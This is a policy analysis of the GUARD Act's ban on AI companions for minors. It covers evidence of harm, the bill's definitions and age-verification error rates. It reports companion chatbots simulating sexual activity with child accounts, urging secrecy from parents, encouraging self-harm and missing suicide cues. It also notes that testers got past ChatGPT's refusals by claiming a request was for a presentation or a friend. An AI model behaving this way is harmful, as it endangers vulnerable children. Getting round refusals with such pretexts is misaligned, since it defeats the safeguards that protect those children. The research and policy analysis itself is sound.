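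ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, and another group, the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children talked with 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Nearly 300 of them involved adult characters pursuing romantic relationships or simulating sexual activity with users who were supposedly 12 to 15, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots*. Other characters offered drugs or told the child to keep secrets.

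The test shows that someone using a child's account could easily obtain such messages, but not how often ordinary children receive them, because the researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations. They also counted harmful interactions per hour rather than as a share of all replies, so their result can't be compared directly with those of other tests. Both groups campaign to keep minors off these platforms.

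Surveys of minors give a better idea of ordinary experience. Common Sense Media found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult. Hinduja and Patchin asked about a wider range of harms, and 47% of the teenage users in their survey reported at least one. Gallagher reports that 32% said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, and 23% had felt manipulated or pressured.

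It is also unclear how often the chatbot starts a sexual conversation. Aura's keyboard recorded only what the children typed, so Maheux and colleagues could see that many children took part in sexual role-play, but not whether the chatbot had suggested it, gone along with it or refused.

### Self-harm content

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers in distress. Its report, *Fake friend*, classed 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the text-based crisis service Crisis Text Line, puts the rate at 44% for a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The harmful responses included a suicide plan. When ChatGPT refused a request, the testers could often get an answer by saying it was for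 a presentation or a friend.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison for the bill because it tested companions and general-purpose assistants in the same way. A researcher posed as adolescents who were suicidal, had been sexually assaulted or were using drugs, and held one conversation about each problem with each of 25 chatbots. Two pediatricians then graded the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

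| Result | 15 companions (45 conversations) | 10 general assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized that the user needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The test was small and used invented patients, but these differences are large. They support the committee text's decision to treat companions more strictly than other chatbots. However, the general assistants, which minors could keep using, also responded inappropriately in one conversation out of six.

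In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether 10 therapy and companion chatbots would endorse bad ideas from three fictional teenagers. Nagata and colleagues report that nine supported a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI. Three supported a girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without detecting that she meant suicide.

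Zuromski and colleagues found that newer general-purpose models do clearly better when a simulated teenager says something explicit, such as "I want to end it." These models still often miss hints spread over several messages, which is how many adolescents talk about suicide. Companion chatbots did worse, and in some tests failed even with explicit statements. In June 2026, *CAREBench* reported child-safety gaps in every current leading model it covered. That test used written prompts from children at risk and from people seeking to harm a child, so it provides little evidence about long conversations with a companion.

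Nagata and colleagues report that in Hinduja and Patchin's survey of teenagers, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Most companies' policies forbid such messages. The teenagers decided for themselves what counted as encouragement, and nobody checked their answers against the conversations.

### Addiction, loneliness and mood

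The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but not chatbot addiction. Researchers who study whether people can become addicted to chatbots use the signs of other behavioral addictions as criteria, such as distress when a person stops and relapse after quitting.

Some teenagers say they feel addicted to companion chatbots. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analyzed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support or creative play and then found it hard to stop. They wrote about withdrawal, relapse, lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so the posts don't show how many teenagers feel addicted.

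In a Common Sense Media survey, 20% of AI users aged 9 to 17 said going without AI for a month would be somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of daily users. The question covered every kind of AI, so a child who relied on it for homework could also have given that answer.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers should drop the "addiction" narrative they have carried over from social media debates. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules, but recommends parental controls and more research instead of bans.

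The best experiment on habit formation gives some support to that view. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial in which 183 people were randomly assigned either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But this was not a trial of teenagers, and people told to use a companion may form weaker attachments than people who seek one out.

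In studies that followed users of the companion app Replika, many valued the chatbot's emotional support, while some had trouble disengaging, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). The paper also describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but showed more signs of problematic use. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that companions can ease loneliness and distress, but that intensive use is linked to lower well-being, particularly among people with little support offline. None of this work focused on minors, who may respond differently.

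### Evidence of benefit

Some teenagers say that AI companions help them interact with other people. Robb and Mann found that 39% of companion users had practiced social skills with a companion and then applied them in real life, most often starting a conversation. The figure was 45% for girls and 34% for boys. Four in five users spent more time with friends than with companions. Robb and Mann still recommend that no one under 18 use AI companions, because they judge that the potential for serious harm outweighs the benefits.

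In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, though only 25% chose "very." The researchers warn that users may rate the advice highly because it flatters them rather than because it is good. Of these users, 63% had told nobody that they sought advice this way, so a parent or doctor would often have no chance to correct a mistake.

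Without a chatbot, some teenagers may get no help at all. McBain and colleagues noted in their earlier study that about 40% of adolescents with major depression receive no mental health care. A chatbot can also direct a child to other help. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. The share was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely.

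Much of this evidence is about general-purpose chatbots, which the committee text would still let minors use unless the chatbots behaved as companions. The main evidence that minors would lose something under a companion ban is Robb and Mann's figures for social skills, but their definition of a companion included some uses of ChatGPT, and nobody has measured whether the teenagers' social skills improved.

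### What the evidence can show about cause

The tests show that certain messages, sent from a child's account or by someone posing as a child, lead some chatbots to give sexual or dangerous replies. They cannot show how these replies affect children, because no children take part.

Surveys collect answers from real children, but usually only once. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use could make children lonelier, lonely children could use AI more, or a third factor, such as bullying, could cause both. Common Sense Media says in its report that a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the changes that parents described at the Senate hearing.

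Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. Nagata and colleagues describe one such study of Chinese adolescents. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on AI later, often because they wanted an escape or social contact. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health afterward. This is the most direct evidence about minors, and it counts against the simple claim that chatbots make healthy teenagers depressed.

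The study measured dependence on AI in general and average changes in anxiety and depression, so it does not show that companions are safe for teenagers who are already unwell. The lawsuits, by contrast, are about particular conversations with teenagers in crisis. If distressed teenagers are the most likely to seek out a chatbot, the poor crisis responses that Brewster and colleagues recorded become more worrying, because those teenagers would receive them.

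There is almost no evidence on whether companion chatbots affect minors' suicide risk. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to see how talking to chatbots affected their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help. Ordinary trials would probably miss such an effect. If companions caused a crisis in one out of 10,000 teenage users, a trial with 183 participants would almost certainly record none, but there would be about 200 crises among two million users. Researchers also could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers to use a companion. It would be more practical to follow large numbers of minors and study their chat records, or to compare teenagers before and after a company or state cut off their access.

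## What counts as an AI companion, and the ban for minors

The committee text's effect on teenagers would depend mainly on its definition of an AI companion, which Hawley's substitute rewrote almost completely. The new definition clearly covers a chatbot that plays a teenager's boyfriend, but whether it covers a tutoring chatbot with a name and a personality is much less clear.

### The two definitions of an AI companion

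Both versions of the bill define an AI companion as an AI chatbot that meets certain conditions. The conditions in the introduced text focused on what a company designed its chatbot to do, while those in the committee text focus on how the chatbot behaves.

| | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Always required | The chatbot "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" | The chatbot acts in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" |
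| Also required | It "is designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of "interpersonal or emotional interaction" or of "friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication" | At least one of the following: |
| Affection or disclosures | – | It "exhibits persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment directed toward the user", or else it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" |
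| Persona | – | It "presents at least one persistent identity, persona, or character" and also "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity" |

Almost every modern chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, so the definition in the bill as introduced depended on the words "encourage or facilitate," which could be read broadly. Shortly before the markup, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the bill, noted that a homework helper might say "good question" and a shop's chatbot might apologize for a problem. Either remark could arguably facilitate interpersonal interaction. EFF warned that high school students could lose access to help with algebra.

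The committee text does not mention design, so a company could not avoid the ban by showing that it built its chatbot for office work if the chatbot in fact behaves like a romantic partner. However, a friendly tone would no longer be enough to make a chatbot a companion. The sponsors rewrote the bill's findings to match, describing the dangers of companions instead of chatbots in general. After the vote, EFF acknowledged that the change addressed some of its broadest concerns, but it still considers the definition unclear in borderline cases.

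### How the committee definition works

To count as an AI companion, a chatbot must always meet the opening condition, which concerns simulating a relationship or an emotional interaction. The main difficulty is that "sustained" clearly applies to "interpersonal relationship", but may not apply to "emotional interaction".

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that her dog has died, and it comforts her for five minutes. This conversation probably doesn't count if the interaction has to be sustained, but it might if any emotional interaction is enough. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, because "a sustained" appears only once, before both nouns. Courts often, though not always, apply an adjective at the start of a list to every item in it.

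To count as an AI companion, a chatbot that meets the opening condition must also do one of two things. One is to show affection or respond to emotional disclosures. The affection must be "persistent", so a chatbot that tells a user every evening that it missed her would qualify, but one that says once that it is glad to help would not. The emotional disclosure test is much easier to meet because it depends largely on what the user says. Many children discuss their feelings with AI, and any chatbot that replies without changing the subject arguably meets the test. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion would therefore usually depend on the opening condition.

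The other is to present a lasting persona and claim to be a certain kind of being. A name alone is not enough. For example, a chatbot called Max that describes itself as a software program has a persistent identity but does not claim to be sentient or fictional. A chatbot that plays a vampire presents itself as a fictional character, even if it reminds the user in every conversation that it is an AI. The bill does not explain "social entity", the vaguest term in the definition, which could mean a friend, a study partner or possibly a brand mascot.

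The bill also leaves open whether a chatbot can be a companion for some users and not for others. The definition describes behavior toward "the user", and the same product may help one teenager with math and flirt with another. Some of the children whose typing Maheux and colleagues analyzed used ChatGPT for romance or friendship. The bill doesn't say what number or share of users must use a chatbot this way for it to count as a companion.

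The rules on age checks suggest that the "AI companion" label applies to the whole product, because a company must verify new users' ages when they create an account, before the chatbot can act as a companion to them. If so, a few users' romantic conversations could require age checks for everyone. A company might avoid this by putting companion features in a separate service with its own accounts.

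### The definition of a chatbot and its exclusion

Under the bill, an AI companion must be an AI chatbot, and a chatbot's responses must be "not fully predetermined." The bill therefore doesn't cover a character whose writers scripted every line, even if the lines are affectionate.

The definition also excludes narrow tools that meet two conditions. The program's responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", and it must be unable to respond on a range of topics beyond "a narrow specified purpose." A museum guide that can discuss only the paintings on display probably meets both. A gardening assistant that can also write a history essay fails the second condition, even if nearly everyone uses it only for gardening questions.

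Neither version of the bill defines "contextualized replies." The phrase probably means replies tied to the task at hand, which would make the two conditions overlap heavily. "Unable" is also difficult to apply. Many companies build a narrow chatbot by instructing a general-purpose model to stay on topic, and users can sometimes get around those instructions. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot is "unable" to discuss other subjects if it normally refuses to.

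The bill's criminal section repeats the exclusion word for word, so an excluded program would be exempt from the criminal offenses as well as the companion ban. It would also be exempt from the duty to tell users that it is not human. The bill has no other exclusion for particular kinds of software. Ambrose recommends that chatbot laws have clear definitions with carve-outs, and McQue reports that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

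### Applying the definition to six products

A **Character.AI persona** is the clearest case of an AI companion. The characters give unscripted replies and can talk about almost anything, so they are AI chatbots. One that acts as a teenager's romantic partner for months simulates a sustained relationship, shows persistent affection and presents itself as a fictional character, so it would be a companion under either version of the bill.

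A student who questions a chatbot playing Napoleon for ten minutes is a harder case, because the conversation has a persona but hardly a relationship. But the words "at least one" persona suggest that a single chatbot can have many characters. If a court treated all of Character.AI as one chatbot, its romantic characters would make the whole service an AI companion, and the Napoleon character would be covered too.

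**A general assistant with memory and a warm tone** counts as an AI chatbot because it answers questions on any subject. It usually describes itself as an AI, so it probably doesn't meet the persona test unless "social entity" has a broad meaning. But it may well respond to emotional disclosures, and the result then depends on whether it simulates a sustained relationship.

Memory makes a chatbot more likely to count as a companion. An assistant that remembers a user's preferred citation style is still a tool, but one that remembers a breakup and later asks how the user is coping is behaving more like a friend. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported Common Sense Media's finding that the teen version of ChatGPT talks to teenagers like a friend. That finding would help a government lawyer argue that the chatbot is a companion, but it would not settle the question,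 since a friendly style is not necessarily a sustained relationship.

A homework tutor presented as a named cartoon owl may fall under the exclusion if it can discuss only algebra. If it helps with every school subject, it is probably an AI chatbot, and the owl is a persistent fictional character. Whether it is also an AI companion then depends on whether it simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship. It probably doesn't if it only explains equations, but it might if it greets a child by name every afternoon, remembers last week's bad grade and says it is proud of her.

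Hawley told the committee that the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The committee text has no exception for education, but it partly supports his claim because the ban covers only companions that a company makes "publicly available to end consumers." A tutor that a company supplies only to school districts, and that students reach through a school login, arguably falls outside that wording, although the same tutor in an app store would fall within it. K-12 Dive also quotes Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center, who called tutors with personas a "gray area." Washington and Oregon avoided much of this uncertainty by explicitly exempting educational tools in their 2026 laws.

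A teenager returning broken headphones tells a shop's service bot that she is furious, and the bot says it is sorry. If the bot can discuss only orders and returns, the exclusion probably applies. If it can discuss anything, it is an AI chatbot, and her anger might count as an emotional disclosure. EFF argues that a service bot's attempts at empathy could therefore make it a companion. This is one of EFF's weaker examples, because a short exchange about a refund does not simulate a sustained relationship. The argument works only if a brief emotional interaction is enough and an apology for faulty headphones counts as one.

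Most video-game characters speak scripted lines and are not AI chatbots. A character whose lines are generated during play could be one, unless it can talk only about the game. A shopkeeper who sells potions has a fictional persona but no relationship with the player, while a character who travels with the player for 60 hours and falls in love is much closer to a companion. The developer could argue that the character loves the hero of the story, not "the user" holding the controller. The bill has no exception for games, so a court would have to decide whether that distinction matters.

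Many mental-health apps would probably still count as AI companions, even though the committee text drops the introduced text's mention of "therapeutic communication". An app that asks a teenager about her mood every day and generates a sympathetic reply invites emotional disclosures and simulates a continuing relationship. An app that leads her through fixed breathing exercises does neither, and its responses are predetermined. An app that a clinic provides only to its own patients might also be outside the ban because it is not publicly available.

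It is unclear whether the bill covers apps that fall between those examples, since an app's maker could argue that mental health is a narrow purpose. It is just as hard to say whether minors should lose these apps. Therapy and companion chatbots endorsed harmful ideas in Clark's tests, which is a reason to cover them. But many depressed adolescents receive no care, and the bill makes no exception for apps that a doctor recommends or that trials have shown to be safe.

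### How the ban works

Under Section 6 of the committee text, if a company's age check "determines that an individual is a minor", the company must prohibit that person from using any AI companion it offers to the public. The ban covers all of these companions, even if the company checked the person's age on only one.

The ban depends on the result of the age check, so that result matters more than the user's real age. If a 17-year-old passes as an adult, the company has not broken section 6, although it may have broken section 5 if its method of checking was too weak. If a 30-year-old cannot prove her age, the company must verify that she is an adult before it restores her account, and the bill gives her no right to appeal. EFF criticized the introduced text for lacking an appeal process, and the substitute did not add one.

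Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The parent could pass the age check, but the committee text requires "each individual accessing an AI companion" to have an account, so the child would need a separate account, which the company would have to refuse. The duties fall only on companies, so neither the parent nor the child would face a penalty for trying.

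The ban is the same for everyone under 18. ITIF, the technology think tank that published Ambrose's report, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds differ in maturity, as do individual 16-year-olds. It would rather give parents better controls, which is the approach of a rival Senate bill. Hinduja and Patchin's finding that younger teenagers reported more harm gives this objection some support. But Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, so a lower age limit would leave out some of the teenagers whose deaths led to the bill.

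Minors could still use chatbots that are not companions, for example to translate a menu or get ideas for a short story, and no company would have to ask their age first.

### Whether companies would exclude minors more widely

Hawley says that the bill does not ban chatbots for minors, which is true of the committee text. ITIF disputes his claim and calls the bill a "ban to keep them off chatbots entirely". It supports this mainly by describing the benefits of AI companions as tutors, coaches and therapists, which is an argument against the companion ban but does not show that the bill would ban other chatbots.

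Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar claim in The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026), warning that a generation without access to AI tools would not learn to use them. Hizkias may have had the introduced text in mind, since Roll Call reported that the committee released the amended version only after the markup. But even the introduced text would have let minors use chatbots that were not companions.

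EFF argues more convincingly that a company unsure whether its chatbot is a companion would choose the safest course, which may be to block minors, remove conversational features or abandon the product. It thinks small developers are especially likely to do so because they can least afford a mistake.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a company earns $120 a year from each teenage subscriber. The maximum civil penalty for one violation is $250,000, so even a one-in-2,000 chance each year of incurring it over a subscriber has an expected cost of $125, more than the subscriber brings in. A court could impose much less than the maximum, and the bill doesn't make clear whether each user would count as a separate violation, but cautious lawyers tend to plan for the worst case.

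The committee's changes weaken this argument in one respect. Under the introduced text, every chatbot company would have had to check its users' ages, so it would already have known which users were minors and could have blocked them at little extra cost. Now a company whose chatbot is not a companion could block minors reliably only if it chose to check adults too, and some adults would leave rather than show identification.

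Companies are therefore more likely to overreact by making their chatbots blander for everyone. A company could avoid both the age checks and the ban by stopping its assistant from remembering personal problems or expressing affection. Adults who like those features would lose them too. The sponsors might welcome part of that result, since the bill is meant to stop chatbots from acting like a teenager's best friend. The harm would be greater if companies also made their chatbots worse at responding to a teenager in distress, for fear of engaging with "emotional disclosures."

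### Character.AI's restriction on minors

On October 29, 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the bill, the companion chatbot company Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to "open-ended" chats with its characters, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. The change took effect on November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of affected users at roughly two million, about 10% of the platform's 20 million users.

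The company cited news reports, questions from regulators and advice from safety experts and parents. It also acknowledged concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." That concern is close to the sponsors' reason for banning companions outright instead of only regulating their content.

Minors could still use the platform's video and image features, along with a new format called Stories. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that users pick two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices that steer the plot. The committee text would probably allow a format like this. If users mostly choose between options, the program may not accept open-ended input, in which case it would not be an AI chatbot. The characters also relate more to each other than to the user.

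Character.AI's restriction may have been broader than the committee text would require, because it covered every open-ended chat with a character, not just romantic or emotional ones. That fits EFF's prediction. But Character.AI was facing lawsuits over children's deaths and had built its whole business on personas, so its decision is not a good guide to what a general-purpose chatbot company would do. OpenAI, which faced similar lawsuits, kept ChatGPT open to teenagers.

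The restriction's effectiveness is less clear. Child safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that Character.AI users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. A typed birth date alone would not satisfy the GUARD Act. However, Hwb's guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so it may not reflect the checks the company used later.

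Some teenagers may have switched to other chatbots. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, acknowledged this possibility in an interview carried in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He hoped other companies would adopt the same policy. A federal ban would reduce the problem by applying to every company that offers companions to the American public, although teenagers could still look for services that ignore the law.

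Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the restriction took effect. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Neither explanation mentions the loss of teenage users. Losing a tenth of its users probably hurt the company, but the bankruptcy is poor evidence that a companion business cannot survive without minors.

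The bankruptcy shows a weakness of voluntary restrictions, which a company's next owner may not keep. The company said it would shut the platform down if it could not find a buyer willing to run it. The states that filed a notice in the bankruptcy case want any sale to include protections for children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) that the company's chatbots had exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct and encouraged them to hide content from their parents. Some or all of those conversations may date from before the restriction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses Character.AI as an example in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) to argue for legal duties over voluntary commitments. The GUARD Act would bar a new owner from reopening the companions to minors.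 Without it, that decision would depend on state law, the terms of the sale and the owner's policy.

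## How users' ages would be checked, and the risk to privacy

The committee's biggest change to the age checks was to limit them to AI companions. The bill as introduced had required them for every AI chatbot. Adults would still have to prove their age before using a companion.

The bill as introduced required companies to obtain "age data" from each user. Hawley's substitute requires them to verify only that the user is an adult, so a company could comply by getting a yes-or-no answer, without learning anyone's birth date.

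### One existing user and one new user

Suppose a 45-year-old man has been talking to an AI companion for two years when the law takes effect. On that day the company must freeze his account and every other existing account for the companion. The bill doesn't define "freeze", so it is unclear whether he could still read his old conversations. To get the account back, he must complete what the bill calls a "reasonable age verification process", for example by photographing his driver's license. The company then classifies him as an adult and restores the account.

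The freeze would apply even if he had voluntarily proved his age a month earlier. The company could perhaps rely on that check and restore his account at once, if the method met the bill's standard.

Later the company must "periodically re-verify" his account. Since an adult stays an adult, a second check is mainly useful for catching accounts that have changed hands, such as one a father has passed on to his daughter. The bill sets no interval, and a company could reasonably read "periodically" to mean once a year. The committee text doesn't require users to prove their age every time they talk to a companion, though The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that they would have to produce ID, biometric identifiers or financial data each time.

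Suppose a 16-year-old tries to open a new account. The company must check her age then, before she can start a conversation. Typing a birth date that would make her 19 is not enough. If she then shows a genuine ID, the company must classify her as a minor and block her from all its public AI companions. If she gives up without showing anything, she gets no account, and the company never learns that she is a minor. The bill has no procedure for reclassifying her when she turns 18, so she would presumably have to come back with proof of her age.

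### Which proofs of age would count

The committee text lists five kinds of acceptable proof:

- a government-issued ID, or another form of identification that authentic documents back up
- age information from the user's account at a financial institution, such as a credit card account
- age information from the account the user has for the operating system of a phone or computer
- age information from the user's app-store account
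- "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult"

Age information from a bank, app store or operating-system maker counts only if it comes from identification that the person once showed to that company. A birth date that the owner typed into a phone account would not qualify.

The fifth item could allow methods that need no ID, including software that estimates age from a face. A company using such a method would have to show that it can establish adulthood "with reasonable certainty." The bill does not define that phrase with an error rate, so a company could not know in advance whether letting through one minor in 20, or one in 200, would be acceptable.

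The committee text bars a company from accepting a user's bare statement or typed birth date as proof of age. It also bars the company from treating someone as an adult because they share an internet address or device with an adult it has already checked. Without that rule, a company could treat a teenager as an adult because her mother had been checked on the same laptop.

The committee dropped a requirement that would have made the checks more intrusive. The bill as introduced would have required each user to go through every verification measure a company used, so a company that used both face scans and ID checks would have had to demand both from everyone. Under the committee's version, the company could scan faces first and ask for ID only from people who look young.

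### Rules for handling the data

A company may collect only the personal data "minimally necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the law. It must protect the data against unauthorized access, send it only with industry-standard encryption, and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary for those purposes. It may not share, transfer or sell the data to any other entity.

The bill as introduced placed these duties only on the chatbot company. The committee's version also applies them to any contractor that carries out the checks, and the chatbot company remains liable if it uses one.

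The rules leave several gaps:

- **Retention:** There is no fixed deadline for deletion. A company that faces penalties of up to $250,000 per violation might want to keep copies of IDs to prove that it had checked its users, and could argue that this was necessary to "maintain compliance."
- **Encryption:** The explicit encryption rule covers data in transit. For stored data, the bill requires only "reasonable data security" and protection against unauthorized access. Encrypting stored IDs may well be part of that, but the bill leaves the point to interpretation.
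- **Sharing:** Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop a contractor from passing data back to the chatbot company that hired it. The bill expressly allows contractors, so a court would very probably let them report a yes or no. Whether they could also report a birth date is less certain.

The committee also added a ban on hiring age-checking firms that are incorporated in, have their main place of business in, or are "closely affiliated with" a covered nation. The defense procurement law that the bill cites defines covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban keeps Americans' identity documents away from contractors in those countries, but a Chinese company that offered its own companion app to Americans could still check its users' ages itself.

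### ID checks and age tokens

In a typical online ID check, the user photographs a driver's license or passport and then takes a live selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. The comparison is meant to stop a teenager from using an older brother's license. A genuine ID gives an exact birth date, so errors usually occur when the software accepts a convincing fake or a borrowed document, or rejects an adult because the picture is blurred.

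Using an ID to prove that a user is over 18 also reveals their name, face and usually their address. An age token avoids most of this exposure. A trusted issuer, such as a bank or a state licensing agency, checks the person's ID once and puts the token, a digitally signed statement that the holder is an adult, on their phone. When a companion app requires proof of age, the phone sends the token. The app verifies the signature, which only the issuer could have made, and confirms that the user is an adult without identifying them.

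Simple tokens still carry a privacy risk, because if a phone presents the same signature everywhere, the companies behind two apps could compare records and work out that they have the same user. Some systems prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that lets the phone prove it holds a valid signature without revealing the signature. Even then, a token is only as reliable as the original ID check, and it doesn't show whether the owner has lent the phone to a younger sister.

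The committee text would allow age tokens, and its operating-system and app-store routes could use them, but it wouldn't require companies to accept them. A privacy advocate could argue that the "minimally necessary" rule favors tokens wherever they are available, since a company that can simply get confirmation that a user is an adult has little reason to collect a passport photo.

### Estimating age from a face

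Age-estimation software estimates a person's age from a single picture of their face, and the company can delete the picture as soon as it has the result. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person.

The best public tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran software from many developers on about 11 million government photos, including visa pictures and mugshots. In the August 2025 update, the most accurate program estimated ages with an average error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photos taken at immigration offices.

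Estimates can also shift for no obvious reason. The NIST team tested the programs on nearly 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily over many years. The estimates changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the program.

Because of errors of that size, companies usually set the threshold above 18. Under a policy called Challenge 25, the software accepts people whose estimated age is 25 or more and sends everyone else to another check, usually an ID. A higher threshold lets fewer minors through but sends more adults to the second check.

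With the bar at 25, Hanaoka and colleagues found that software from Regula, one of the strongest performers, passed 0.3% of minors and sent 12.6% of adults to a second check. Software from Yoti, another developer, passed 1.6% of minors and stopped 9.2% of adults. Both results are weighted averages over many ages, and they conceal large differences:

- **Age:** Regula's software passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds but 2.4% of 17-year-olds. It accepted only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds, so nearly all the youngest adults would need another form of proof.
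- **Sex and birthplace:** Among 17-year-olds, the same software passed about 7% of girls born in East Africa but only 0.2% of boys born in East Asia. Most programs passed more girls than boys.
- **Picture quality:** Programs generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office photos of similar people. A teenager's selfie may be closer to the webcam picture.

NIST did not test disguises, makeup or other attempts to fool the software, and it did not let people try again. If a 17-year-old had a 2.4% chance of passing each time and every attempt were independent, she would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The real figure is probably lower because the software tends to make similar errors on the same face, and a company can limit the number of tries.

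NIST published newer results on May 15, 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog's software had the lowest rate of minors passing a Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. This figure may not be comparable with Regula's 0.3%, because NIST calculates the rate in several ways for different ages and groups, and the article doesn't specify which one it used. The article also reports that the newest programs have lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups.

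### Predicting age from behavior

A company can also guess a user's age from how they use its service. OpenAI began doing this across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. A user who chats mainly after school hours might look younger than one who chats during the working day. The company's current help page also lists the general topics of conversation.

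This method requires nothing from most users, but it has the worst published error rate of any discussed here. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so that rate would mean ChatGPT treated about 12 million minors as adults. The 12% figure emerged from an internal dispute about a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI then postponed. The company has said it continues to improve the system, so the rate may have fallen since.

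The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and resented having to hand over more personal information to get out. YouTube's similar system has wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Neither article gives an error rate.

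Predicting age from behavior would suit the GUARD Act poorly even if it were more accurate. The committee text requires a check when a person creates an account, before there is any behavior to analyze. OpenAI also lets people use the adult version unless something suggests they are young, although it says it chooses the teenage version when it is unsure. Under the bill, by contrast, nobody may use a companion until the company has verified that they are an adult. Prediction might still help a company decide which accounts to re-verify first.

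### What the error rates mean for a million accounts

If a companion service has 1,000,000 accounts and minors hold 10% of them, an age check that passes 5% of the minors and refuses 2% of the adults would admit 5,000 minors and refuse 18,000 adults. The check would wrongly refuse more than three adults for each minor it wrongly admitted, even though its error rate is lower for adults, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

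The table repeats the calculation with the rates NIST measured. In these rows, the software sends the adults it stops to a second check instead of refusing them.

| Check | Minors passed | Out of 100,000 | Adults stopped | Out of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 5,000 | 2% | 18,000 |
| Regula, bar at 22 | 2.1% | 2,100 | 6.9% | 62,100 |
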